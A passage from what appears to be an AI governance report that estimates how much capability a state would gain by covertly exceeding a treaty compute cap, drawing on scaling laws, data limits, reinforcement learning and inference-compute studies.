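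If the next big invention works this way, it will steepen the compute slope and help a violator more than a permitted developer. In these results, the advantage over the old design roughly doubled with each tenfold rise in compute. A state at ten times the cap would then gain twice as much from a similar invention as a developer at the cap, so its 10x excess would be equivalent to 20x. Its lead would grow from 0.39 to 0.50 capability units, or from 16 to 20 months. Premise 3 of MARGINAL, that the slope does not steepen near the cap, would be false, which would moderately weaken the argument.

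If algorithmic progress depends on scale, permitted developers would also improve more slowly than past rates suggest, because part of the measured progress came from running known methods at ever larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them, so capability stagnates once compute stops growing. But it adds that researchers facing a lasting limit might develop methods that suit small runs, as university labs already do to some extent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues more firmly that some advances work at any scale, and cites DeepSeek-V3 as a near-leading model built with restricted hardware.

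The experiments are a weak basis for predictions about a cap. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. The team did not experiment with training data or cover reinforcement learning. Ho still gives the result considerable weight because other researchers have also found that some designs scale better than others. But two such changes in eleven years don't make a third likely during any particular treaty.

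### Whether a cap would slow the research

Researchers need compute to test ideas, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, progress depends entirely on the compute spent on experiments, and each improvement takes more effort than the last. If that compute stops growing, algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller factor each year.

This would matter far more for large excesses than for small ones. Suppose a treaty froze both experiments and research staff, and progress started at 5.9x a year. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of how quickly new ideas get harder to find at OpenAI. If that estimate holds and the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, permitted developers would match a 2x excess after 7 months instead of 5, a 10x excess after five and a half years, and a 100x excess after almost seventy years. These figures are only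 illustrative, and a cap on final training runs alone would freeze neither experiments nor staff.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, examined how much compute past innovations had taken. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP of all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips to test.

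Barnett found that capping each project's total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The MIRI draft is looser than either limit, since it allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities and applies its cap of 10^24 FLOP to each training run, not to a project's total.

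A count of innovations gives them all equal weight, though, and Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gains to two, the transformer and Chinchilla. The MIRI cap would have allowed both, since inventing the transformer took little compute and even Chinchilla took only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A cap could still keep researchers from seeing the value of an invention that looks unremarkable in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to make such inventions harder to find as well as harder to use, so they think regulation could slow progress substantially.

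Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research used more compute than he counted. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute, because they would stop weak experiments early and choose ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett also covered only pretraining methods in two open model series, so he may have missed research inside the leading companies that used a lot of compute.

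The compute used to develop new algorithms is rising too. Among innovations that took a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the typical such innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. Limits on research compute at that level could constrain algorithmic progress in a way they would not have in the past. The MIRI draft restricts algorithmic research directly, so its restrictions would not depend on that growth. If they cut progress to 2x a year, a 10x excess would last more than three years.

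## When data runs short

The estimates so far assume that a violator who adds compute also adds training text. If the text runs out, the data term in the Chinchilla law stops shrinking. At 10^27 FLOP that term makes up about two thirds of the reducible loss, so even an infinitely large model would remove only the other third. The gain from breaking a cap therefore depends on how much unused training text the violator has.

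### How much text a run needs

Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting this ratio into C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, gives D = √(20C / 6). The amount of text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, or about 3.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the web pages search engines index contain 510 trillion tokens, though the figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion. Much of this text is junk, and Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use 10 to 40 percent of web text without hurting their models. That leaves 13 to 52 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and 51 to 204 trillion from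 the indexed web. These stocks have probably changed little since, because web text grows by only about 3 percent a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

The table shows how many passes a compute-optimal run would have to make over each of the two pools, whose sizes are rounded to 30 trillion and 100 trillion tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens needed | Passes over 30 trillion | Passes over 100 trillion |
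|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 90 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 10^28 | 9.1 trillion | 180 trillion | 6 | 1.8 |
| 10^29 | 29 trillion | 580 trillion | 19 | 6 |

Under the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, a violator would have enough text, since even a 100x violation needs 18 trillion tokens, less than the smaller pool. Under a cap of 10^27, training a permitted model would already take two passes over the smaller pool. A 10x violation would take six passes, and a 100x violation would take 19. A developer that had collected and filtered the whole indexed web would need six passes only for a 100x violation.

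The size of the pool also depends on how selective the developer is. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training run whose first phase used about 20 trillion tokens. The developers trained on the best web text several times and left out the large supply of medium-quality text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, offer a reason to be selective. They trained small models on combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer text made compute 12 times more effective, compared with only 3.7 times for the newer designs.

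Commercial developers run short of text sooner than the table implies. They often train a smaller model on more text than is optimal, because small models are cheaper to run for millions of users. Villalobos and colleagues say that Llama 3 70B had about ten times the optimal amount for its size. At that ratio, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need 180 trillion tokens instead of 58 trillion. The developer of a covert model with few users can skip this overtraining and use less text than a company with the same compute.

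### What repeated text is worth

The journal paper *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) reports the classic experiments on repeating training text, which date from 2023. The team trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, and varied how many times each model trained on the same text. For a given amount of compute, up to four passes over the text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. Further passes helped less and less. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the result as meaningful gains up to about 16 passes and none after 40.

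The team described this decay with a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))).

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. The larger R* is, the more slowly repeated tokens lose their value. The effective amount of data never exceeds U × (1 + R*). In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) got an R* of about 24 when they refitted the formula to the original runs and 7.8 when they fitted it to their own. With an R* of 24, four passes are worth 3.8U fresh tokens, and unlimited passes are worth at most 25U. With an R* of 7.8, the figures are 3.5U and about 9U.

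A serious flaw in the formula is that its predicted loss never rises. In practice, a model trained too many times on the same text starts to memorize it and gets worse at predicting new text, a problem called overfitting. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 team dropped most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that loss eventually rose.

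Lovelace and colleagues kept those runs. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and added a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

penalty = P × R^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ.

P and the three exponents come from the fit. The penalty grows faster than the number of repeats (δ is about 1.7), and it is larger for bigger models and smaller pools of text. Among the runs with repeated text, the new law explained 99 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 58 percent for the decay formula. Under the ordinary Chinchilla law, the best use of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP is a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten passes. Under the new law, it is a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes, and that model's loss was 0.14 nats lower.

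In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text by comparing each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. At around 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes. According to their fitted curves, the best way to use more compute on a fixed pool of text is to increase model size and passes together until the model has read everything about five times, after which more compute makes the model worse. By then it has used roughly 40 times the compute that a single pass would justify. If that held for large models, extra compute would stop helping at about 10^28 FLOP with 30 trillion tokens and 10^29 with 100 trillion.

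That limit is less strict than it looks, because Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which discourages memorizing by pulling parameters toward zero throughout training. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its standard value cut overfitting by about 70 percent. Their models were still improving at 400 times the compute that a single pass over the data would justify.

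Kim and colleagues went furthest in using compute to save text. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. The standard recipe, with the best choice of model size and number of passes, reached a loss of 3.75. With weight decay up to 30 times higher than usual, loss kept falling as models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. They did better still with ensembles, training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. The estimated limit for ever larger ensembles of ever larger models was 3.17, and the standard recipe would need 5.2 times as much text to match it. Those limits are extrapolations, but an ensemble of five models that they did train matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much text. The advantage held in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

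Some of these tricks overlap. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words, had seemed much better than ordinary models at learning from limited text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that most of this advantage vanished once ordinary models also had strong weight decay. Hiding random words from an ordinary model during training still helped, but only as much as having 1.3 times the text.

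### Ten times the compute on the same text

Suppose a developer at the cap has used all the text it can get, and a violator has the same text but ten times the compute. The extra compute will give the violator some fraction of the usual gain, depending on how many times the developer has already trained its model on that text.

The first five rows below apply the law of Lovelace and colleagues to model sizes they tested. The permitted model has 40 million parameters and trains on 800 million tokens, either all different or 200 million read four times. With ten times the compute and enough fresh text, its loss would fall by 0.63 nats, the usual gain. The last three rows start from a model in Kim's experiments that has 300 million parameters and was trained with 16 passes over 200 million tokens. The trends in that study suggest a usual gain of roughly 0.4 nats.

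| Passes by the permitted model | What the violator does | Share of the usual gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same size, 10 passes | 76% |
| 1 | 10 times larger, 1 pass | 89% |
| 1 | 3.2 times larger, 3.2 passes | over 99% |
| 4 | 3.2 times larger, 13 passes | 80% |
| 4 | 6.3 times larger, 6.3 passes | 85% |
| 16 | One larger model, of any size | up to 35% |
| 16 | Ensemble of eight models | about 60% |
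| 16 | One model trained on text from that ensemble | about 50% |

After the text runs out, a violator can use the first tenfold excess of compute with almost no loss of efficiency, provided it spends that compute on both a larger model and a few more passes over the text. The loss becomes serious only when the permitted developer has already made many passes over its own text. In that case, an ensemble recovers more of the loss than a larger model can, but running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. Training a single model on the ensemble's output avoids most of that extra compute.

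These results come from tiny models, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extend such laws to large scale. For example, in a 10x violation of a 10^27 cap, a 9-trillion-parameter model might read 58 trillion tokens 3.2 times. The estimated penalty for rereading is 0.56 nats with the constants for standard weight decay, about eight times the entire reducible loss of a model at the cap, but only 0.0002 nats with the constants for strong weight decay. Neither estimate deserves much trust. A safer check is to put the decay formula into the Chinchilla law, since both are based on larger models. At 10^27 FLOP, the balanced strategy then keeps 96 percent of the usual gain, while a tenfold larger model that reads everything once keeps only 61 percent.

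Based on the compute slope, a 10x excess usually adds about 9 ECI points. Under a cap of 10^24, a violator would get the full gain. Under a cap of 10^27 with 30 trillion tokens of text, a model trained at the cap would make two passes over the data, and a 10x violator might gain 8 or 9 points. A further tenfold increase would start from six passes and might add only 5 to 8, so a 100x excess would be worth perhaps 13 to 17 points instead of 18. These estimates assume that the ECI gain shrinks in proportion to the improvement in loss. The smaller gains support premise 3 of MARGINAL, that the slope does not steepen near the cap, but the effect is modest, and a large violation of a high cap would still increase capability.

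A covert model that specializes in software may hit the limit sooner. Chai and Xiong found that code tolerates less repetition than prose, probably because it is more predictable. With the same amount of text per parameter, loss was lowest after about four passes over web pages but only about three over code. Twelve passes were still better than one for web pages but clearly worse than one for code.

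### Text that other states lack

A defender of SIGNIFICANT can object that a violator may have text that other developers lack. Villalobos and colleagues left private messages out of their estimate because using them raises legal problems and because competing companies hold them. Neither obstacle would necessarily stop a government. It could also collect text from websites that search engines don't index. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including those sites, holds 3,100 trillion tokens. If a country with a tenth of the world's internet users gathered a tenth of that text, and 10 to 40 percent was usable, it would have 31 to 124 trillion tokens. That could double even the larger pool. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so twice the text lets a developer use four times the compute before repeating any of it.

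China is already treating data as a strategic resource. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. But only 1.3 percent of web content is in Chinese, so the plan may be meant more to fill a shortage than to get ahead.

Secret text would also improve a model that stays within the cap. Under a low cap, every developer has more text than it can use, so secret text would help by being better or more specialized, and a state could get that benefit without cheating. Secret text would make the violation itself more valuable only under a high cap, where a shortage of text reduces the gain from extra compute and the secret text would restore some of it.

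### Turning compute into text

A violator with spare compute can also have a model generate new training text. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If the generating model and the model being trained are the same size, training entirely on generated text therefore takes a third more compute than training on existing text. A 10x compute budget then allows 7.5 times as much training, which gives 88 percent of the usual gain if the generated text is as good as fresh human text. If the developer has to throw away nine of every ten tokens to reach that quality, the same budget allows only 2.3 times as much training, which gives 36 percent of the usual gain.

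The main weakness of synthetic text is its quality. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought it had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. A program can often check answers in those fields, so a developer can discard the wrong ones. Several studies had also found that models deteriorate when they train on other models' output.

Kim and colleagues got better results by mixing generated text with the original. They used a 300-million-parameter model to generate training text for a new model of the same size. The new model outperformed the first and roughly matched the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained on the original text alone. The first model had been trained only on the same 200 million tokens, so the improvement must have come from extracting more from them. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound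 Scaling* (2026) pursues the same goal by rewarding a text generator for passages that help the model in training. Methods like these can substitute for additional general text, but they can't supply facts that the original text never contained.

A cap on training compute limits how many tokens a model of a given size can train on, so a developer at the cap can use synthetic text only to replace worse data, whereas a violator can add it to all its other data. Generating the text is inference, so a cap that covers only training would let both of them generate as much as they liked. Under the MIRI draft, pre-treaty models could generate the text.

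## Extra compute spent on reinforcement learning or on longer thinking

The compute slope comes mostly from models that used nearly all their compute for pretraining. A violator could instead spend the excess on reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever led a model to correct answers on tasks that can be checked. RL also teaches models to reason at length. A developer can then improve a finished model's answers by letting it think for longer, which uses inference compute and doesn't count toward a cap on training.

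### Why the first gains were cheap

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, gained a lot from a small amount of RL. An essay by Epoch AI and writers at Google DeepMind compares o1, at its high reasoning setting, with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond's science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on MATH Level 5. The RL probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. By the compute slope, adding a tenth more pretraining compute would have raised the model's score by only about 0.4 ECI points.

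The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in his example. In his view, reinforcement learning mainly made that extra length useful.

The RL itself took little compute, partly because so little RL had come before it. If a score rises with the logarithm of RL compute, going from 10^22 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP adds as much as going from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24, with a hundredth of the extra compute. Another reason is that pretrained models can already do much of what RL rewards. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL. The trained model used fewer different strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), and only 12.7 percent of its answers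 used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts. RL can quickly make a model favor a strategy it already uses sometimes, but teaching it one it almost never tries takes much longer, because that strategy earns few rewards.

### Where the curve flattens

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described the whole course of RL with an S-shaped curve:

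R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B).

R is the share of test problems the model solves, C is the RL compute, R0 is the starting score and A is the highest score the model can approach. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs. The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run, with A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909 GPU-hours, closely predicted the second half.

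The table uses these constants to show how much of the possible gain, A − R0, a developer has made at each level of RL compute.

| RL compute of the permitted model | Permitted model | 2x | 10x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 GPU-hours | 5% | 15% | 74% | 99% |
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 46% | 74% | 98% | about 100% |
| 50,000 GPU-hours | 93% | 98% | about 100% | about 100% |

Increasing RL compute tenfold gives a developer starting from 2,000 GPU-hours 69 percent of the possible gain, but gives one starting from 50,000 only 7 percent. The curve can therefore steepen near the cap, contrary to premise 3 of MARGINAL, if the cap stops permitted developers well before the curve's midpoint. The premise holds past the midpoint, where the gains soon run out.

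The ceiling is specific to the model, training method and set of problems. Letting the model write longer answers raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 in these experiments. A larger model had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Training methods matter as much. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A covert team that missed such a detail could not make up for it with any amount of extra RL.

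Early results may not show how soon a run will level off. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, plotted against the logarithm of compute, and both fitted almost perfectly. When the team continued the runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code leveled off. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports straight-line gains at a leading company and says the model also improved on tasks it had not seen in training. But Meta measured compute in training steps, which does not show how far the model was from its ceiling.

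Gains from RL can also be narrower than gains from pretraining. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Their error rate fell as a power law in RL compute, and larger models learned faster, though this advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. The training barely helped with code or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A violator would therefore need checkable tasks in the field it cares about. It might not need many, since reusing each problem up to 25 times did not noticeably hurt performance.

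### How RL compares with pretraining

Ord estimated the long-run return on RL from charts that OpenAI published for o1. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33 to 66 percent, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute, used for longer thinking, raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Each tenfold increase in RL therefore added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference, so ten times the RL was worth about three times the inference. Ord combined this with estimates that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference. Matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would then take a millionfold increase in RL.

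By the same arithmetic, ten times the RL has only about the same effect as 2.2 times the pretraining. It adds 3 ECI points, while ten times the pretraining adds 9. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the charts contain few points and that OpenAI had removed the numbers from their compute axes. It also notes that the recipe of Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of an older method. Doubling Ord's slope would raise the gain from ten times the RL to about 6 points. The true figure probably varies so much between methods and fields that both numbers are rough guides at most.

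A rough guide is enough to show how a developer should divide its compute. Suppose capability in ECI points is

9.2 × log10(P) + 3.1 × log10(R) + a constant,

where P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute. For a fixed total, the score is highest when RL gets 3.1 / (9.2 + 3.1), or about 25 percent. If RL has only 1 percent of the pretraining compute, its next FLOP adds about 33 times as much as another FLOP of pretraining. That explains why the first reasoning models were such a bargain. It also means that a permitted developer could get the bargain without cheating, by moving compute from pretraining to RL.

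Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a similar division of compute by experiment. They pretrained small models on human chess games, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. The best share of compute for RL rose from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter one. The close agreement with Ord's figures is partly luck, since chess models differ greatly from general ones. The more useful finding is that models pretrained on more data improved faster during RL, a pattern that also held for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Extra pretraining may therefore add more than the formula implies, because it also makes later RL more effective.

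Under the formula, the gain from a 10x compute excess depends on how a violator divides it between pretraining and RL. Suppose a permitted developer spends 25 percent of its compute on RL. A violator gains about 12 points by increasing both stages tenfold, about 10 by spending the whole excess on pretraining, and about 5, or less if the model is near its ceiling, by spending it all on RL.

### What longer thinking is worth

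A state that obeys the cap can respond to a covert model by letting its own model think for longer. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), written before reasoning models existed, estimated that a developer could use a tenth of the training compute if it used 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

A newer estimate falls within that range. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for MIRI's governance fellowship, compared the best scores of models at different levels of training and inference compute. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. According to the post, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much inference to perform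 equally well, but these token counts give a ratio of only about 14.

These ratios count tokens, and each token takes less computation on a smaller model. If both developers divide their compute optimally, a model at the cap has about a third as many parameters as one with a 10x excess, so using 25 times as many tokens takes only 8 times as much inference compute.

| Excess ratio to match | Tokens, at 14x per tenfold | Tokens, at 25x per tenfold | Inference compute, at 25x per tenfold |
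|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.2x | 2.6x | 1.9x |
| 10x | 14x | 25x | 8x |
| 100x | about 200x | about 630x | about 63x |

For a small number of important tasks, letting a smaller model think longer takes far less compute than training a larger one. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a permitted model has about 90 billion parameters, and a covert model trained with 10 times the compute has about 290 billion. If a task takes the covert model 10,000 tokens, it uses about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The permitted model needs 250,000 tokens and 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP. It could do about 230 million such tasks before its extra inference compute matched the extra 9 × 10^24 FLOP spent on training the covert model. The covert model's owner would save money only by using it on a very large scale, but would also get each answer sooner.

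Longer thinking can make up for less training compute only until it stops raising scores. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off with more tokens for models from every period, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. A violator can also let its own model think for longer, so the permitted model cannot catch up at the highest scores. The models Ruiloba Portilla compared came from different developers, so some of the advantage may come from better methods rather than more compute.

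OpenAI's two open models, released on the same day, avoid most of that problem. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, used nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much with each additional token. The smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, a test of using tools to serve customers. Larger models generally made better use of extra tokens on harder benchmarks, so longer thinking is probably least effective at making up for a permitted model's smaller training compute on the tasks where a covert lead matters most.

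Developers can also spend inference compute on repeated attempts at a task. If one developer makes n attempts and another makes m equally good ones, the best attempt is equally likely to be any of them, so the first developer wins with probability n / (n + m). A developer with 25 attempts against a rival's one would win 96 percent of the time. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares this baseline with the progress of four AI agents working on problems with up to 100 million tokens. At first, the agents improved faster in one long session than they would have through separate attempts, but eventually they improved more slowly. On one packing puzzle, dividing the tokens among three sessions would beat a single long session about four times in five.

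Repeated attempts can erase a covert lead when failures have little consequence and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. A permitted model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts. By the earlier estimates from Krajewski and colleagues, a 10x covert model would succeed in 11 to 28 percent of single attempts. But if the permitted model's chance is only 0.1 percent, 25 attempts raise it to 2.5 percent. And in an attack on a network, the first failure may alert the defenders.

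### What a single excess ratio hides

Adding all training compute into one total can make a large step in capability look like a tiny violation. In Ord's example, RL compute starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute. Increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9 percent, so a developer already at the cap would have an excess ratio of 1.09x. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

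The problem is greatest for pre-treaty models. If GPT-4o's pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP, the RL that produced o1 took less than 10^24. RL alone raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent. Epoch AI puts that RL at a fifth of the model's pretraining compute, and Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75 percent. These estimates imply between 10^23 and 7 × 10^23 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP on each new training run would have allowed both RL runs.

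The MIRI draft's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would have forbidden R1-Zero's run and probably o1's. It would reduce the capability of new, permitted models very little. By the formula above, a developer with 10^24 FLOP would ideally use 2.5 × 10^23 of it on RL. If the developer could use only 10^23 on RL and put the rest into pretraining, the model's score would fall by only half an ECI point. The limit therefore mainly restricts further training of pre-treaty models.

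A post-training limit works only if it counts the compute used to generate the model's attempts. In the smaller runs by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated attempts and 16 updated the model. Inspectors who counted only the updates would miss most of the GPUs' work, and a state could claim that the other 64 GPUs were running ordinary inference.

Longer thinking can also be used for training. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers more directly, and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that companies do this in a continuing loop. But such a loop is becoming more affordable, because the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen about 73-fold a year. Epoch AI adds that compute totals often leave out the compute used to generate training text, train teacher models,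 and train the reward models that grade answers during RL.

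## When a capability difference is a strategic difference

A covert training run may gain a state some index points or a longer time horizon. That gain makes a strategic difference only if it changes what the state can do or how its rivals must respond, which neither figure shows. Even a modest gap in scores can make a strategic difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before.

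Premise 4 of MARGINAL is that a small difference in scores is not a strategic difference. Whether that is true depends on how a capability's value rises with the score that measures it.

### Why gaps in loss close

The fullest argument that leads lose their importance comes from Gundlach and colleagues in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer whose budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4x a year) and better algorithms (2.8x a year). The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold. Under the Chinchilla law, the gap between their losses after t years is

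loss gap = A × (a^t × C0)^(−α) − A × (b^t × C0)^(−α).

C0 is the compute both start with, a is 3.9, b is 14 and α is 0.155. Both terms shrink toward zero, so the gap eventually closes even though the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing. At first the gap widens. It peaks at what the paper calls the inflection time,

t* = ln(ln b / ln a) / (α × ln(b / a)).

With these numbers the peak comes after 3.3 years, when the leader has about 70 times the meek developer's compute. With Kaplan's exponent it comes after about 10 years.

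The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps. If a task requires p correct answers in a row, the chance of success is the score on a single answer raised to the power p. The meek model then has to be nearly perfect on each answer before it can compete. In the paper's version, the largest gap shrinks as p rises, though mostly because the fitted scores stop at 80 percent, which limits success on a five-answer task to 0.8^5, or 33 percent.

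Market data only partly support the argument. Models within a fixed low price range have moved much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, but when Gundlach and colleagues used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

A treaty violator differs from the leader in this argument because its compute stays at a fixed multiple of the cap, so its advantage in loss never widens. Its lead can shrink, stay constant or grow, depending on the measure. Suppose it retrains every year at ten times the cap, and methods improve 5.9x a year for everyone. Its advantage in loss then shrinks by 24 percent a year, halving every two and a half years, while its lead on the ECI stays at about 9 points. Its lead in task length grows. If its first model can handle tasks of 2.8 hours when permitted models can handle one hour, a year later the figures are 6.4 and 2.2 hours,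 so that lead has more than doubled.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

Three of the people behind the *Meek Models* paper later worked out which measures behave in which way. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider any measure P(C) that is differentiable and never falls as effective compute C rises. They call it meek if, for every pair of growth factors b > a > 1 and every starting compute C0,

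P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0) → 0 as t grows.

Otherwise, they call it mighty. A measure with an upper limit is always meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, that is, if P(C) / log log C falls to zero. This second result assumes that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. Hardly any useful measure grows that slowly, since going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP raises log log C by only 3 percent.

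The capability gap doesn't grow on every measure. If the score is log log C, where C is training compute, the gap settles at a constant. If the score rises with log C, the gap grows steadily, and if it rises as a power of C, the gap grows exponentially.

These conditions assume that the leader's compute keeps growing relative to its rival's. For a violator at a fixed excess ratio, the same reasoning puts the border at log C instead of log log C. The lead fades if an unbounded score rises more slowly than log C and grows if the score rises faster. Under Premise 2 of MARGINAL, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, which is exactly the border, so the lead stays the same size.

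| Measure | Upper limit? | Lead of a violator that stays at 10x the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss | Yes | Shrinks from the start |
| Accuracy on a fixed test | Yes | May widen at first, then closes |
| Orders of magnitude of error removed | No | Constant |
| ECI | No | Constant, about 9 points |
| Time horizon | No, if the power law continues | Constant as a ratio, growing in hours |
| Economic value | Unknown | Depends on what buyers pay for |

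Accuracy and time horizon can measure the same improvement. If a model makes an error on a fraction ε of steps, the longest task it can finish with probability q is about −ln(q) / ε steps long. As ε approaches zero, accuracy approaches 100 percent, while the horizon grows without limit. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so a model trained on a small budget eventually becomes as good as any other for this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and keeps benefiting from a larger model.

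Time horizon may not belong among the mighty measures in the table. Whitfill and colleagues tentatively fitted a falling elasticity, and if it kept falling indefinitely, the horizon would approach a ceiling and the measure would count as meek.

Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much economic value a capability difference has, because it will vary between industries. A company that needs a fixed job done reliably gains little from a better model once a cheap one can do it. In a market where only the best product sells, the leader would benefit from even a small advantage. They also ask for more research on how revenue grows with investment in compute, because leading developers can keep widening their lead in compute only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for it.

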